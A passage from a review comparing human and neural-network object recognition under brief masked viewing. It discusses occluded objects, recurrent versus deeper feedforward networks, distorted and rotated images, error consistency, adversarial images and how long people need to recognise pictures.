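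2. It multiplies each stored object by its match and adds the results. For the tail this gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, and for the wheels 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −2.
3. It limits every value to between −1 and 1. The result is (1, 1, −1), a complete dog.

Now suppose a bicycle hides the dog's tail and adds wheels to the picture. If the system treats the hidden tail as absent and the wheels as part of the animal, the picture matches the car better than the dog. Pattern completion would then produce a complete car and even change the visible fur from 1 to −1. Explaining away prevents this:

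1. The system recognises the bicycle, which is in full view.
2. The bicycle accounts for the wheels and covers the place where a tail would be, so the system resets both features to 0.
3. The remaining feature, fur, matches the dog, and pattern completion can fill in the rest.

Pattern completion, which requires knowledge of the hidden object, can therefore work together with explaining away, which requires knowledge of the occluder. If parts of an object are missing, as in most of Tang and colleagues' pictures, there is no visible occluder to explain their absence.

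### A loop that completes patterns

Tang and colleagues built a network that completes patterns by adding a loop to AlexNet. They connected the 4,096 units of its fc7 layer to one another as a Hopfield network, a recurrent network whose connection weights store a set of patterns. Activity starts from AlexNet's ordinary response to a picture and moves step by step towards a stored pattern:

h(t) = f(W × h(t − 1))

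Here h(t) is the list of fc7 activities at step t, W contains the connection weights, and f keeps each activity within fixed limits. Tang and colleagues set W from the responses to whole objects and trained the category classifier only on whole objects, so neither learned from partial ones.

AlexNet without the loop did worse than people whenever less than 40% of an object was visible, as did several deeper feedforward networks. Adding the loop significantly raised AlexNet's accuracy on partial objects, to 57%. Most of the improvement came within 10 to 20 steps, as the network's responses to partial objects moved towards its responses to whole objects of the same category. The loop also made the network's pattern of easy and hard objects more like people's.

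Tang and colleagues then gave the network the mask that people had seen, feeding AlexNet's response to it into the loop after a chosen number of steps. Accuracy was 58% when the mask arrived after 256 steps and 37% when it arrived after two. The early mask changed the activity before it could settle near a stored pattern.

This shows that interrupted pattern completion can produce a masking effect, but a system that slowly accumulates evidence would also do worse if a mask arrived early. The match in timing is also loose. In a preprint with the same title, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) compared the network with people by equating 0 steps with 25 ms and 256 steps with 150 ms. On that scale, 20 steps end at about 35 ms, so the network would make most of its improvement long before the 100 ms at which masks still affected people. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that steps and milliseconds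 can't be compared directly.

The network also does not show where completion happens in the brain. Tang and colleagues put the loop only in fc7 to change AlexNet as little as possible. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* reports that people complete hidden shapes by extending edges and following symmetry, even when the result conflicts with their memory of the whole object. A store of whole objects at the top of the network would not easily produce such errors. The review *Amodal completion across the brain* describes an fMRI experiment in which early visual areas represented only the visible parts of an object up to 100 ms, but the completed object after 250 ms. Other human studies disagree about whether early areas take part.

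More direct evidence for completion through recurrence comes from mice. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* reports an experiment on illusory contours, edges that the visual system infers where none is drawn. Some neurons in the upper layers of V1 responded to these contours. When researchers stimulated those neurons with light, the activity pattern for the contour appeared in V1 without any picture. Connections within V1 can therefore complete a pattern, at least for simple contours, but the experiment did not test recognition of hidden objects.

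### Networks that name the occluder first

Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, looked for explaining away in networks not explicitly designed to do it. They trained 23 kinds of network on small greyscale pictures of two overlapping items, each a T-shirt, a pullover, a bag or an ankle boot. The front item covered 50 to 75% of the one behind it. Some networks were feedforward. Others had loops within layers, and some of these also had feedback from later layers to earlier ones.

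Most recurrent networks had to name the front item at the second-to-last step and the hidden item at the last. If they use explaining away, having to name the front item should help them with the hidden one. Kang and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- Almost all these recurrent networks named the hidden item better when they also had to name the front item first than when they had to name only the hidden one. Networks that named both at once, including the ordinary feedforward networks, did slightly worse on the hidden item when they had to name both.
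- Naming the hidden item first did not help with the front item. Practice at naming two items is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit.
- Recurrent networks that named the front item first did better on the hidden item than networks that used the reverse order, even with the same number of processing steps before naming the hidden item.

The order of naming also mattered in more realistic pictures. Kang and colleagues trained CORnet-R, another recurrent network in the CORnet family, on computer-generated scenes in which one object covered 30 to 50% of another. The network recognised the partly hidden object better when it named the occluder first. This advantage shrank as the network ran for more steps but remained significant.

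To test whether information about the occluder caused the benefit, Kang and colleagues replaced the network's activity after the first step with activity from an identical network that had seen the same hidden item behind a different occluder. The network then made more errors on the hidden item. Swapping information about the hidden item in the same way had little effect on naming the occluder. Errors on the hidden item increased most when they replaced activity in the early layers, which suggests that the network uses information about the occluder to interpret fairly simple features.

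This is good evidence that the network uses what it has already computed about the front item, but it doesn't show that the network performs the simple subtraction in the bicycle example. Kang and colleagues say the detailed mechanism is only partly understood. The training also imposed the order of the two answers, and it is not known whether the brain processes an occluder first.

Kang and colleagues therefore looked for a similar effect in people. Viewers saw a single object for 500 ms and then, after a gap of 25 or 50 ms, a picture of two overlapping objects for 400 ms. They had to choose which of two objects had been behind the other. When the single object was the upcoming occluder, 76.5% of their answers were correct, compared with 72.5% when it was a random object. They also answered about 40 ms faster. The analysis included only 41 of the 182 people who started the experiment, mainly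 because many failed attention or accuracy checks.

Ordinary priming, in which seeing an object makes it easier to recognise again, should favour the occluder, so it doesn't obviously explain why people recognise the object behind it better. Adaptation might explain it. If neurons that respond to the occluder fire less after the preview, the hidden object's features will stand out more. That would discount the occluder without requiring the brain to use the occluder's identity to reinterpret the picture. Also, 400 ms is much longer than the exposures in most comparisons with networks, so the experiment doesn't show that people can explain away an occluder within a brief glimpse.

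Kang and colleagues also built Recon-Net, a network that does explaining away more explicitly. It receives one picture of the overlapping items and another of the front item alone. Over five steps, it repeatedly generates an image of the complete hidden item, using each image to improve the next. These reconstructions were then given to a classifier that had never seen an occluded item. It recognised them almost as well as a classifier trained on occluded items recognised the original pictures. Some early reconstructions showed the wrong kind of item and changed to the right one over later steps. Recon-Net did much worse when the hidden items could appear in any position and at any angle, unless additional networks first corrected for position and angle. Reconstructing an object in detail seems considerably harder than naming it.

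### Could a deeper feedforward network do as well?

Rajaei and colleagues compared AlexNet with a hierarchical recurrent ResNet, which had five layers and loops that let each layer process its own output repeatedly. Without the loops, it processed each picture in a single pass. Both networks recognised fully visible objects about as well as people did, but only the recurrent one matched people on partly covered objects. It needed 13 recurrent stages to reach human accuracy when 60% of the object was covered, and 43 when 80% was covered.

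Rajaei and colleagues also used RSA to compare the networks with MEG responses to objects that were 60% covered. The two networks matched the responses from 80 to 150 ms about equally well. From 151 to 300 ms, only the recurrent network explained anything that the other did not. They treated the earlier period as mainly feedforward, but Anthes and colleagues found two phases within the first 150 ms in monkeys, which makes this division less certain.

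However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of recurrence from that of depth. Rajaei and colleagues made their recurrent network by redrawing a 152-layer feedforward ResNet as five layers with loops. Its advantage over the eight-layer AlexNet might come from its many more processing steps. They acknowledge that the recurrent network is functionally equivalent to a very deep feedforward one, and that much deeper feedforward networks might handle occlusion better. Tang and colleagues make a similar point about their own model.

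Kang and colleagues tested depth more directly by training all their networks on occluded pictures. They counted how many processing steps could lie between the input and the answer, whether from layers or repeated passes. This number predicted accuracy much better than the number of adjustable weights did, although accuracy levelled off beyond about eight steps. A feedforward network with 12 convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent network and better than most of the others. Forcing some of its layers to share weights, as the steps of a loop do, made it slightly worse.

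Feedforward networks could also benefit from explaining away. Kang and colleagues had some of them identify the front item at an intermediate layer and the hidden item at a later one. These networks recognised the hidden item better than matched networks that identified the items in the reverse order. Explaining away therefore needs a suitable sequence of steps, but not necessarily recurrence. Recurrent networks were, however, far more accurate than feedforward ones with the same number of adjustable weights. This advantage may matter more for a brain, which has a limited number of visual areas, than for a computer.

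Some of the difference between people and networks in recognizing partly hidden objects may also come from experience rather than from a network's lack of recurrent connections. In *Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like recognition*, Coggan and Tong (2024) trained identical convolutional networks on ordinary photographs, or on photographs partly covered by either plain artificial shapes or other photographed objects. Training with either kind of occluder improved recognition. Photographed occluders also made the networks' errors more like people's, on individual pictures and across types of occluder. Artificial shapes made errors on individual pictures more human-like, but made the pattern across types of occluder less human-like.

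Such differences can go unnoticed if researchers compare systems only on pictures of whole objects. Kang and colleagues trained networks of the same design with or without occluded pictures, then tried to predict the activity of one from the other. The two kinds of network responded almost identically to whole objects but quite differently to occluded ones, especially in later layers. A network could therefore match the brain closely on whole objects and still process occluded ones differently.

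## People and networks under brief viewing

If a short exposure and a mask leave people with little more than a feedforward sweep, people should perform like feedforward networks. They should get about as many pictures right and tend to get the same ones wrong. Researchers can test both predictions without recording from the brain by giving people and networks the same pictures and answer choices.

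### Early signs of similarity

Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, showed 26 people computer-generated pictures of airplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships. Each picture appeared for 25 ms, followed by a blank screen for 25 ms and a noise mask for 100 ms, so the SOA was 50 ms. The objects varied in size, position and angle at seven levels, from no variation to a great deal.

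Kheradpisheh and colleagues chose this SOA to interrupt feedback from IT to V4, which they estimated to take 40 to 60 ms, and from IT to V1, which they estimated to take 80 to 120 ms. By those estimates, the fastest signals from IT to V4 could still arrive in time. The researchers accept that masking does not completely rule out feedback.

The study compared people with seven networks of eight or nine layers and one of 19. When the objects varied most and appeared on natural backgrounds, two of the smaller networks did about as well as people, and the other five smaller networks did worse. The best layer of the 19-layer network did better than people. Extra layers helped only when the objects varied a lot. With no variation, a simple classifier working directly on the pixels beat most of the networks.

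These scores depend on training as well as on processing. For each level of variation, a classifier learned from 1,500 labelled pictures of the same kind before the test, while people had only a few practice trials. A different amount of training could have changed whether the networks scored above or below people.

The study also compared which categories people and networks confused. People most often confused ships and airplanes. On natural backgrounds, the confusions of three networks were hard to tell apart from those of individual people. But this measure is coarse, because a person and a network could both often mistake ships for airplanes without ever being wrong about the same ship.

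A companion study, *Humans and deep networks largely agree* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016), tested the kinds of variation separately. Under masked viewing, people had most difficulty with objects rotated in depth, which turns a different side towards the viewer. Changes of size were the next hardest, then rotation within the picture plane, and changes of position were easiest. AlexNet and the 19-layer network showed largely the same order of difficulty. This similarity may come from the pictures, because turning a car to face the viewer hides most of its length, which would make it harder for almost any system to recognise.

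### Which layers match rapid decisions

*How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (Eberhardt, Cader and Serre, 2016) examined how difficult individual pictures were for people and networks. In the main experiment, 204 people saw 1,800 grey photographs for 50 ms each and had 500 ms to decide whether each contained an animal. The experiment used no mask, because a mask might have impaired recognition of some kinds of picture more than others. People were right 77.4% of the time.

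For each layer of three networks, Eberhardt and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate animals from everything else. They used a picture's distance from the classifier's boundary as a measure of the network's confidence, and compared it with the share of people who had answered correctly. Accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer and reached 95% at the top of VGG16, a 16-layer network, or 97% after extra training on the animal task. The match with people peaked earlier, at about 70% of each network's depth. In VGG16 with the extra training, the twelfth layer matched people best, with a correlation of 0.38. Randomly drawn groups of participants correlated with one another at 0.74.

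So the network's most accurate layers were not the ones that most resembled people, possibly because people who must answer quickly rely on features of intermediate complexity. This explanation fits Xie and colleagues' finding that LOC matched a deeper layer of AlexNet when the mask came later.

If time limits how complex people's features become, a later deadline should shift the best match towards deeper layers. Eberhardt and colleagues tested this with another 77 people. Accuracy rose from 74% with a deadline of 500 ms to 84% with 1,000 ms, but the pattern of matches across layers stayed about the same. This isn't a strong test of the idea, because every picture appeared for 50 ms and no mask interrupted its processing. The earlier deadline may mainly have cut short the decision, or the choice of which key to press.

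### Distorted pictures, 2018 and 2021

In 2018, people were still clearly better than networks at recognising distorted pictures. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) altered photographs in 12 ways, such as adding noise, blurring or lowering contrast. People saw each picture for 200 ms, followed by a noise mask for another 200 ms, and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers limited the exposure to keep the brain's recurrent connections from becoming a major confound.

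Three networks did about as well as people on pictures with altered colours. People did slightly better on low-contrast pictures and much better on noisy, blurred and rotated ones. The networks also made odd errors as the pictures got worse. With strong noise, a 152-layer network labelled almost every picture a bottle, while people still used all 16 categories about equally.

Training a network on one distortion made it better than people at recognizing pictures with that distortion, but often helped little with other distortions. Networks trained on all the distortions except one type of noise got only 11 to 14% of pictures with that noise right, when random guessing would get about 6%. A network trained on that noise got more than 70% right.

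By 2021 the gap in accuracy had largely closed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) again showed people each picture for 200 ms, followed by a mask, and compared them with 52 networks on 17 sets of distorted pictures. The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 sets. People were still better on the other five, which were sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

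The biggest improvement came from more training data. A standard training set had about a million pictures, while some of the best networks had learned from 14 million, 300 million or 940 million. These networks still had no recurrence, so much of the gap in 2018 must have come from what the networks had learned, and a lack of recurrence was not needed to explain that part.

Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the best networks exceed "human feedforward performance", but a mask after 200 ms is late for stopping recurrent processing. Based on the monkey latencies given earlier, the mask's first signals would reach IT about 280 to 310 ms after the picture appeared. By then, monkey IT has already solved most of the pictures that Kar and colleagues chose because they were hard for AlexNet. The human scores therefore probably reflect a good deal of recurrent processing.

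Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that people might have scored higher with more time. A network that beats people at 200 ms might not beat people who can study a noisy picture for several seconds, and the experiment can't show how much the extra time would help.

### Error consistency

To find out whether people and networks fail on the same pictures, Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency in 2021. It starts with how often two observers are both right or both wrong about the same picture. Some of this agreement is due to chance, and two accurate observers agree often just because both are usually right. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

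expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that would be possible:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person gets 70% of pictures right and a network gets 67% right. By chance, they would both be right on 0.70 × 0.67 = 46.9% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.30 × 0.33 = 9.9%, so they would agree on 56.8%. If they actually agree on 60%, their error consistency is (0.60 − 0.568) ÷ (1 − 0.568), or about 0.07. If they agree on 80%, it is about 0.54. A value of 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they agree less often.

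The correction matters most when both observers are very accurate. Two observers who are each right on 95% of pictures must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never err on the same picture. In that case their error consistency would be slightly below 0.

By this measure, a substantial gap remained in 2021. On the 12 sets where the best networks were more accurate than people, more accurate networks did not make more humanlike errors. On the other five they did, and some networks trained on very large datasets came close to human consistency on sketches. Most networks made much the same errors as one another, even when their designs and training methods differed.

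Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the networks share errors because they share training pictures and learn the same shortcuts from them. In support of this, two copies of one network trained on different pictures agreed less than two different networks trained on the same pictures. A standard network also agreed more with a very flexible network than with a highly constrained one. If training has this much influence, a difference between human and network errors does not show that the brain used recurrence.

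### Objects at unusual angles

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) varied the viewing time. They made 147 images with no background from three-dimensional models of 51 objects, such as a cannon and an acoustic guitar. The object was upright in 51 images and rotated to an unusual angle in the other 96.

Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each image for 40 ms and half for 150 ms, followed by 500 ms of flickering coloured noise. Two names then appeared, and participants chose one with no time limit. Afterwards they saw the same images again, with the names alongside and no noise. Each image stayed until they answered, which took two seconds on average.

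Five vision networks chose between the same two names. The table shows average accuracy, with the lead in percentage points.

| | Upright | Rotated | People's lead on rotated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms and a mask | 90.2% | 69.8% | 2.7 |
| People, 150 ms and a mask | 98.0% | 88.4% | 21.3 |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% | 31.8 |
| Five vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% | |

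With 40 ms to view each image, people did barely better than the networks on rotated objects. With 150 ms, people were far ahead, and with unlimited time they recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. The unlimited-time scores come from 12 people, and the statistical tests imply that these were the people who had first seen the images for 150 ms.

With the early mask, cutting viewing time from unlimited to 40 ms lowered people's scores by 29.1 points on rotated objects but only 7.8 on upright ones. Scores near 100% can hide a loss, but the difference remains after conversion to d′. For an unbiased viewer, these averages correspond to a fall in d′ from about 4.6 to 1.0 for rotated objects and from about 4.1 to 2.6 for upright ones.

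The improvement between 40 and 150 ms is easier to interpret than the later one, because only the exposure time and the participants differed between those two conditions. With unlimited time, there was also no mask, and viewers had seen the images before and could move their eyes and check the object against both names. Ollikka and colleagues think having seen the images before made little difference because the task was so easy without a time limit. Any of the other changes could have contributed to the later 10.5-point improvement.

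Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people might need the extra time for accumulating evidence, for recurrence within the visual system, or for exchanges with other areas, such as the prefrontal cortex. They argue that exchanges with other areas begin at 150 ms or later, which is too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 ms. But a mask that starts at 150 ms would not reach the inferotemporal cortex (IT) until about 230 to 260 ms, so signals from the prefrontal cortex could have had time to help.

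These results seem to conflict with the finding that networks had caught up with people on distorted pictures. The kind of picture probably explains more of the difference than viewing time does. Noise and colour changes mostly affect local detail, while rotation changes the overall shape that an object makes in the picture. Limited time might be part of the explanation, but people in that study had 200 ms, and here people already led by 21 points at 150 ms. How the researchers chose the images also matters.

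### How the choice of images affects the gap

Ollikka and colleagues used another network, EfficientNet, to choose the rotated images. They generated 180 random rotations of each object. The final set had 51 images that EfficientNet named correctly and 45 that it got wrong. For each image it got wrong, its answer became the wrong name in the test.

The five networks in the comparison had weaknesses similar to those of EfficientNet, which was not among them. They were right on 80.0% of the images that EfficientNet had named correctly but only 54.2% of those it had got wrong, where guessing would give 50%. People did about equally well on both sets of images at every exposure time.

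The mix of images affects how long people need to match the networks. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random rotations, but its failures made up 47% of the rotated images in the test. If they had made up 14.5%, the five networks would have averaged roughly 76% accuracy. People would have been 6 or 7 points behind at 40 ms, about 12 ahead at 150 ms and about 23 ahead with unlimited time. The near tie at 40 ms therefore depends on the selection, but people's advantage with more time doesn't. Researchers could avoid favouring either side by choosing images without using a network's errors, for example by how long people need to recognise them.

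### Equal scores, different errors

Despite the near tie, people and networks also differed in which images they got wrong. Ollikka and colleagues combined the 12 people who saw images for 40 ms into four groups of three, so that each group had seen every rotated image once. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's.

Low consistency is partly inevitable when people guess. Suppose two viewers recognise the same 40% of images and toss a coin for the rest. Each will be right about 70% of the time. They will agree on all the images they recognise and half of the others, or 70% in total, compared with the 58% expected from their accuracy alone. Their error consistency is therefore only (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. People at 40 ms were right 69.8% of the time in a task with two choices, so they probably guessed often. Even a network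 that perfectly captured what they could recognise might have had a low score.

The two kinds of rotated image provide stronger evidence, because random guesses tend to cancel out in an average. The five networks did 26 points worse on the images that EfficientNet had failed, but people who saw images for only 40 ms did not do significantly worse on them. This qualifies the earlier finding that the same kinds of variation are hardest for people and networks. Rotation in depth can be difficult for both even if they fail on different rotated objects.

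Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail, though they note that a proper test would have to vary an object's texture separately from its structure. Errors on individual images fit this interpretation. The networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matches, but most people identified it correctly. When shown a jellyfish for 40 ms, people tended to mistake it for a lampshade, which has a similar outline, while the networks could use the fine pattern on the jellyfish's surface.

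### Newer models on the same images

Ollikka and colleagues also tested seven models trained on both pictures and text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was right on 97.7% of the rotated images, almost as many as people with unlimited time. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 96.6%, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 84.8%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 62.5%. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so current systems may not share their weaknesses.

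The Gemini results show that a model can match people on these images, but not how it does so. The prompt asked for an answer of one or two words, so the models could not write out their reasoning first. Like people with unlimited time, they received the two names along with the image, and they may have been able to compare each name with what the image contained. The five vision networks scored the image without using the names. Gemini may also have learned from more pictures of rotated objects, or from the test objects, which were available online.

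### Pictures altered to mislead networks

Adversarial examples are another way to test how alike people and networks are. They are pictures altered, often only slightly, to make a network give the wrong answer. For years they seemed to show a basic difference between networks and people, though people usually had plenty of time to look at the pictures. A change that made a network label a panda as a gibbon was invisible to a person.

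In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether changes to pictures designed to fool networks also affect people who see the pictures only briefly. They designed the changes using ten networks, whose input they blurred towards the edges much as the eye does. In the main condition, the changes were up to 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Changes of this size were visible, but generally did not alter what someone with time to look would see in the picture. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 ms, followed by 200 ms of rapidly changing masks, and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

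People made more errors when Elsayed and colleagues had added a pattern to a picture of a cat so that the networks would classify it as a dog. The pattern might have just made the cat harder to see, so the researchers also added the pattern upside down. The upside-down pattern had almost no effect on the networks, and people made fewer errors with it than with the pattern the right way up.

In another condition, both answers were wrong and the changes were slightly larger, at up to 40 steps. For example, people might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the favoured answer more often than chance, so the pattern influenced which wrong answer they gave rather than only hiding the object.

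Such a forced choice can exaggerate how alike people and networks are. According to *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people can often anticipate how a network will label a misleading picture. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement is weak and falls almost to chance after controls for the choice of pictures and answers. The remaining agreement appears to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Slow, deliberate guessing is a less likely explanation for the choices between two wrong answers, because the bias in those choices was significant among people's fastest responses but not among their slowest.

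Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with more time resist adversarial changes to images because they can use sideways and feedback connections. They also suggest that people with unlimited time might be vulnerable to different changes, which feedforward networks are poorly suited to finding. Their main experiment can't test either idea because it did not vary the exposure time. A short exposure also makes any small influence easier to detect. Someone who can clearly see a cat will answer "cat" despite a faint hint of dog, but the same hint may decide the answer for someone who is unsure.

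### The same effects with more time

Later experiments showed that the influence does not depend on brief viewing. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. People were wrong on 13.5% of pictures altered to mislead networks, compared with 8.9% when the added pattern was upside down. The researchers caution that the pattern may sometimes have covered a part of the animal that helps people identify it.

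They therefore designed a task in which the picture's main content could not decide the answer. People saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the picture did not show a cat, but one version had a change that made networks more likely to answer "cat". The other had the same change flipped from left to right. People chose the version that looked more like a cat. Across three such experiments, each with almost 400 people, people tended to choose the version that the networks favoured. The average bias was small, with confidence intervals between 3 and 7 percentage points, but it appeared even with changes of no more than two brightness steps.

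So people remain sensitive to these patterns when they have time for recurrent processing. When nothing else separates the two versions, even a very weak signal can affect which one people choose. In ordinary recognition, the evidence for the vase would easily outweigh that signal, so people would not mistake the vase for a cat.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced much larger effects by designing the changes with a different kind of network. During training, such a network repeatedly sees pictures altered to mislead it and learns to classify them correctly. Larger changes can still mislead it afterwards, and these often look meaningful to people.

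People saw the altered pictures for 200 ms without a mask and chose one of nine kinds of animal. The researchers limited the Euclidean norm of the change across each picture's 150,528 values. At a limit of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. If each value runs from 0 to 1, this limit allows a typical change of about 8% of the full range. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes designed with an ordinary network had hardly any effect on people.

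Gaziv and colleagues then varied the exposure from 100 to 800 ms and found little difference. Even 100 ms without a mask leaves time for recurrence, so this result doesn't show what a single feedforward sweep would do. But if recurrence gradually corrected the error, people should have recovered at least partly by 800 ms. They did not, which suggests that the changes had given the picture real features of the other animal. If so, people who chose that animal were accurately reporting what the picture now looked like, and more time would give them no reason to change their answer.

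## What longer viewing adds to human recognition

A longer look did not help people with the pictures that Gaziv and colleagues had altered, but it helps with many others, including the rotated objects that Ollikka and colleagues used. Recurrence may explain such gains, but people with more time can also move their eyes, test a guess against the picture or compare it with the available answers. Many of these activities take hundreds of milliseconds, so they matter more as exposures grow from milliseconds to seconds.

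### Minimum viewing time

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how long people need to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. They began with 5,000 pictures of 50 kinds of household object, such as bananas, padlocks and power drills. Half came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web, and half from ObjectNet, a test set of photographs people took of objects in their own homes. The researchers cropped each picture around its object and later removed 229 pictures, mainly because of wrong labels or bad crops, which left 4,771.

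In each trial, a picture appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms, or for 10 seconds. A mask followed for 500 ms, and then the viewer chose one of 50 names with no time limit. The viewers were 2,647 people on Mechanical Turk. Seven of them saw each picture at each exposure time, which gave 42 answers per picture and 200,382 in total.

A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which at least half of its viewers, here four out of seven, choose the right name. If nobody recognises a pictured padlock at 17 ms, two people do at 50 ms, five do at 100 ms, and six or seven do at each longer exposure, the picture's minimum viewing time is 100 ms.

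Lucky guesses hardly affect a picture's minimum viewing time, because a guess among 50 names is right only 2% of the time. The small number of viewers affects it more. If 40% of all people would recognise a picture at 50 ms, there is a 29% chance that at least four of seven viewers will. The minimum for a single picture is therefore a rough estimate, and averages over hundreds of pictures are more reliable.

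Most of the pictures were easy for people. The percentages that Mayo and colleagues report for various picture features imply that, of 1,564 ImageNet pictures, about 52% had a minimum viewing time of 50 ms or less, 33% needed 100 to 250 ms, and 15% reached the threshold only at 10 seconds. Mayo and colleagues also ranked pictures more finely, by counting how many of 42 answers were wrong. Easy pictures dominated this ranking for both ImageNet and ObjectNet, even though ObjectNet's creators had tried to make their pictures more varied. Slightly under 90% of a network's score on these collections comes from pictures that are easy for people.

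The pictures in the slowest group may have little in common. There were no exposures between 250 ms and 10 seconds, so viewers might need 300 ms to recognize one picture and 5 seconds to recognize another. Recognizing the first might take only slightly more visual processing, while recognizing the second might take a dozen eye movements.

### Exposure times on home computers

A common 60 Hz screen redraws the picture about every 17 ms, so 17 ms is a single refresh. Mayo and colleagues checked their online results by showing 200 of the pictures to 12 people in a laboratory with a fast monitor. At 17 ms, accuracy in the laboratory was half that online, probably because some home monitors fade pictures in and out slowly, so a picture meant to last 17 ms stays visible for about twice as long. High-speed camera recordings supported this explanation.

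Distraction at home can't explain the difference, because it should have made the online viewers less accurate. At 10 seconds they were indeed about 10 percentage points less accurate than people in the laboratory, who were right almost every time. The two groups did not differ significantly at the intermediate exposures.

An extra 17 ms doubles the shortest exposure but lengthens a 250 ms exposure by only 7%. A picture with a recorded minimum viewing time of 17 ms may therefore need 33 ms. Because the mask follows immediately, the time from picture onset to mask onset (the SOA) is wrong by the same amount. A signal can almost travel from one visual area to the next and back in 17 ms.

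In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about pictures meant to appear for 80 ms, and checked the timing with browser logs. The logged times online had a median of 83.9 ms, and 90% were between 80.3 and 85.1 ms. Laboratory times varied more, with a median of 87.4 ms and the middle 90% between 69 and 121 ms. But a browser log records when the computer changes the picture, so it would miss a slow fade on the monitor.

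### Networks and slow pictures

Most networks also did worse on pictures that people needed longer to recognise. The table shows the percentage of ObjectNet pictures that four networks named correctly.

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, more training pictures | CORnet-S | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 80.3 | 94.0 | 75.2 | 96.6 |
| 50 ms | 79.7 | 89.4 | 71.5 | 94.2 |
| 100 ms | 62.9 | 83.8 | 53.6 | 91.1 |
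| 150 ms | 53.3 | 72.0 | 45.1 | 85.2 |
| 250 ms | 44.8 | 52.9 | 36.8 | 80.5 |
| 10 s | 27.0 | 47.2 | 20.3 | 70.1 |

In the laboratory, people given enough time were almost as accurate on the slowest pictures as on the fastest, while ResNet-50's accuracy was 53 points lower on the slowest. This gap would be expected if recognizing slow pictures requires recurrence, but results from other networks suggest a different explanation. CORnet-S, which has recurrent loops, lost 55 points, while CLIP, a feedforward network trained to match pictures with their captions, lost only 26. Training ResNet-50 on far more pictures, without adding loops, raised its accuracy on the slowest group by 20 points.

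A feedforward network can learn much of what is needed to recognise these pictures. The CORnet-S result is weak evidence against recurrence in general, because that network runs for only a few steps and was trained on far fewer pictures than CLIP.

Unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern in both people and networks. Mayo and colleagues noticed that the pictures people needed longer to recognize tended to show unusual examples of an object, difficult lighting or partly hidden objects. A ResNet-50 learned to classify these pictures later in training than the others. Its answers also settled in later layers for these pictures, and smaller changes to them misled it. A formula combining these three measures predicted whether a picture's minimum viewing time was short, medium or long with 47.7% accuracy. Some of what makes people slower to recognize a picture therefore also makes it difficult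 for a feedforward network, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

### Fragments that take seconds to recognise

A few pictures take people much longer than 250 ms to recognise, even when they are small enough to see in one glance. In *What Takes the Brain so Long*, Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020) studied minimal recognisable images, which are grey fragments of photographs about 15 pixels across. The fragments show, for example, part of a suit or part of a horse. Most people can recognise such a fragment if they have time, but cropping it slightly or lowering its resolution makes it unrecognisable.

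Benoni and colleagues tested ten fragments on 332 students, each of whom saw every fragment once at a single exposure. The students named the object aloud or said they didn't know, and had no time limit for answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the number of students in brackets.

| Exposure | Followed by a mask | No mask |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 18% (32) | 45% (32) |
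| 500 ms | 45% (37) | 48% (36) |
| 1 second | 50% (32) | 59% (49) |
| 2 seconds | 60% (32) | 59% (47) |
| Until the student answered | | 69% (35) |

Another 113 students saw either whole objects or slightly larger fragments. With a mask, they recognised 73% of whole objects after 50 ms and 99% after 200 ms. They recognised 34% of the slightly larger fragments after 200 ms with a mask, but 93% with unlimited time.

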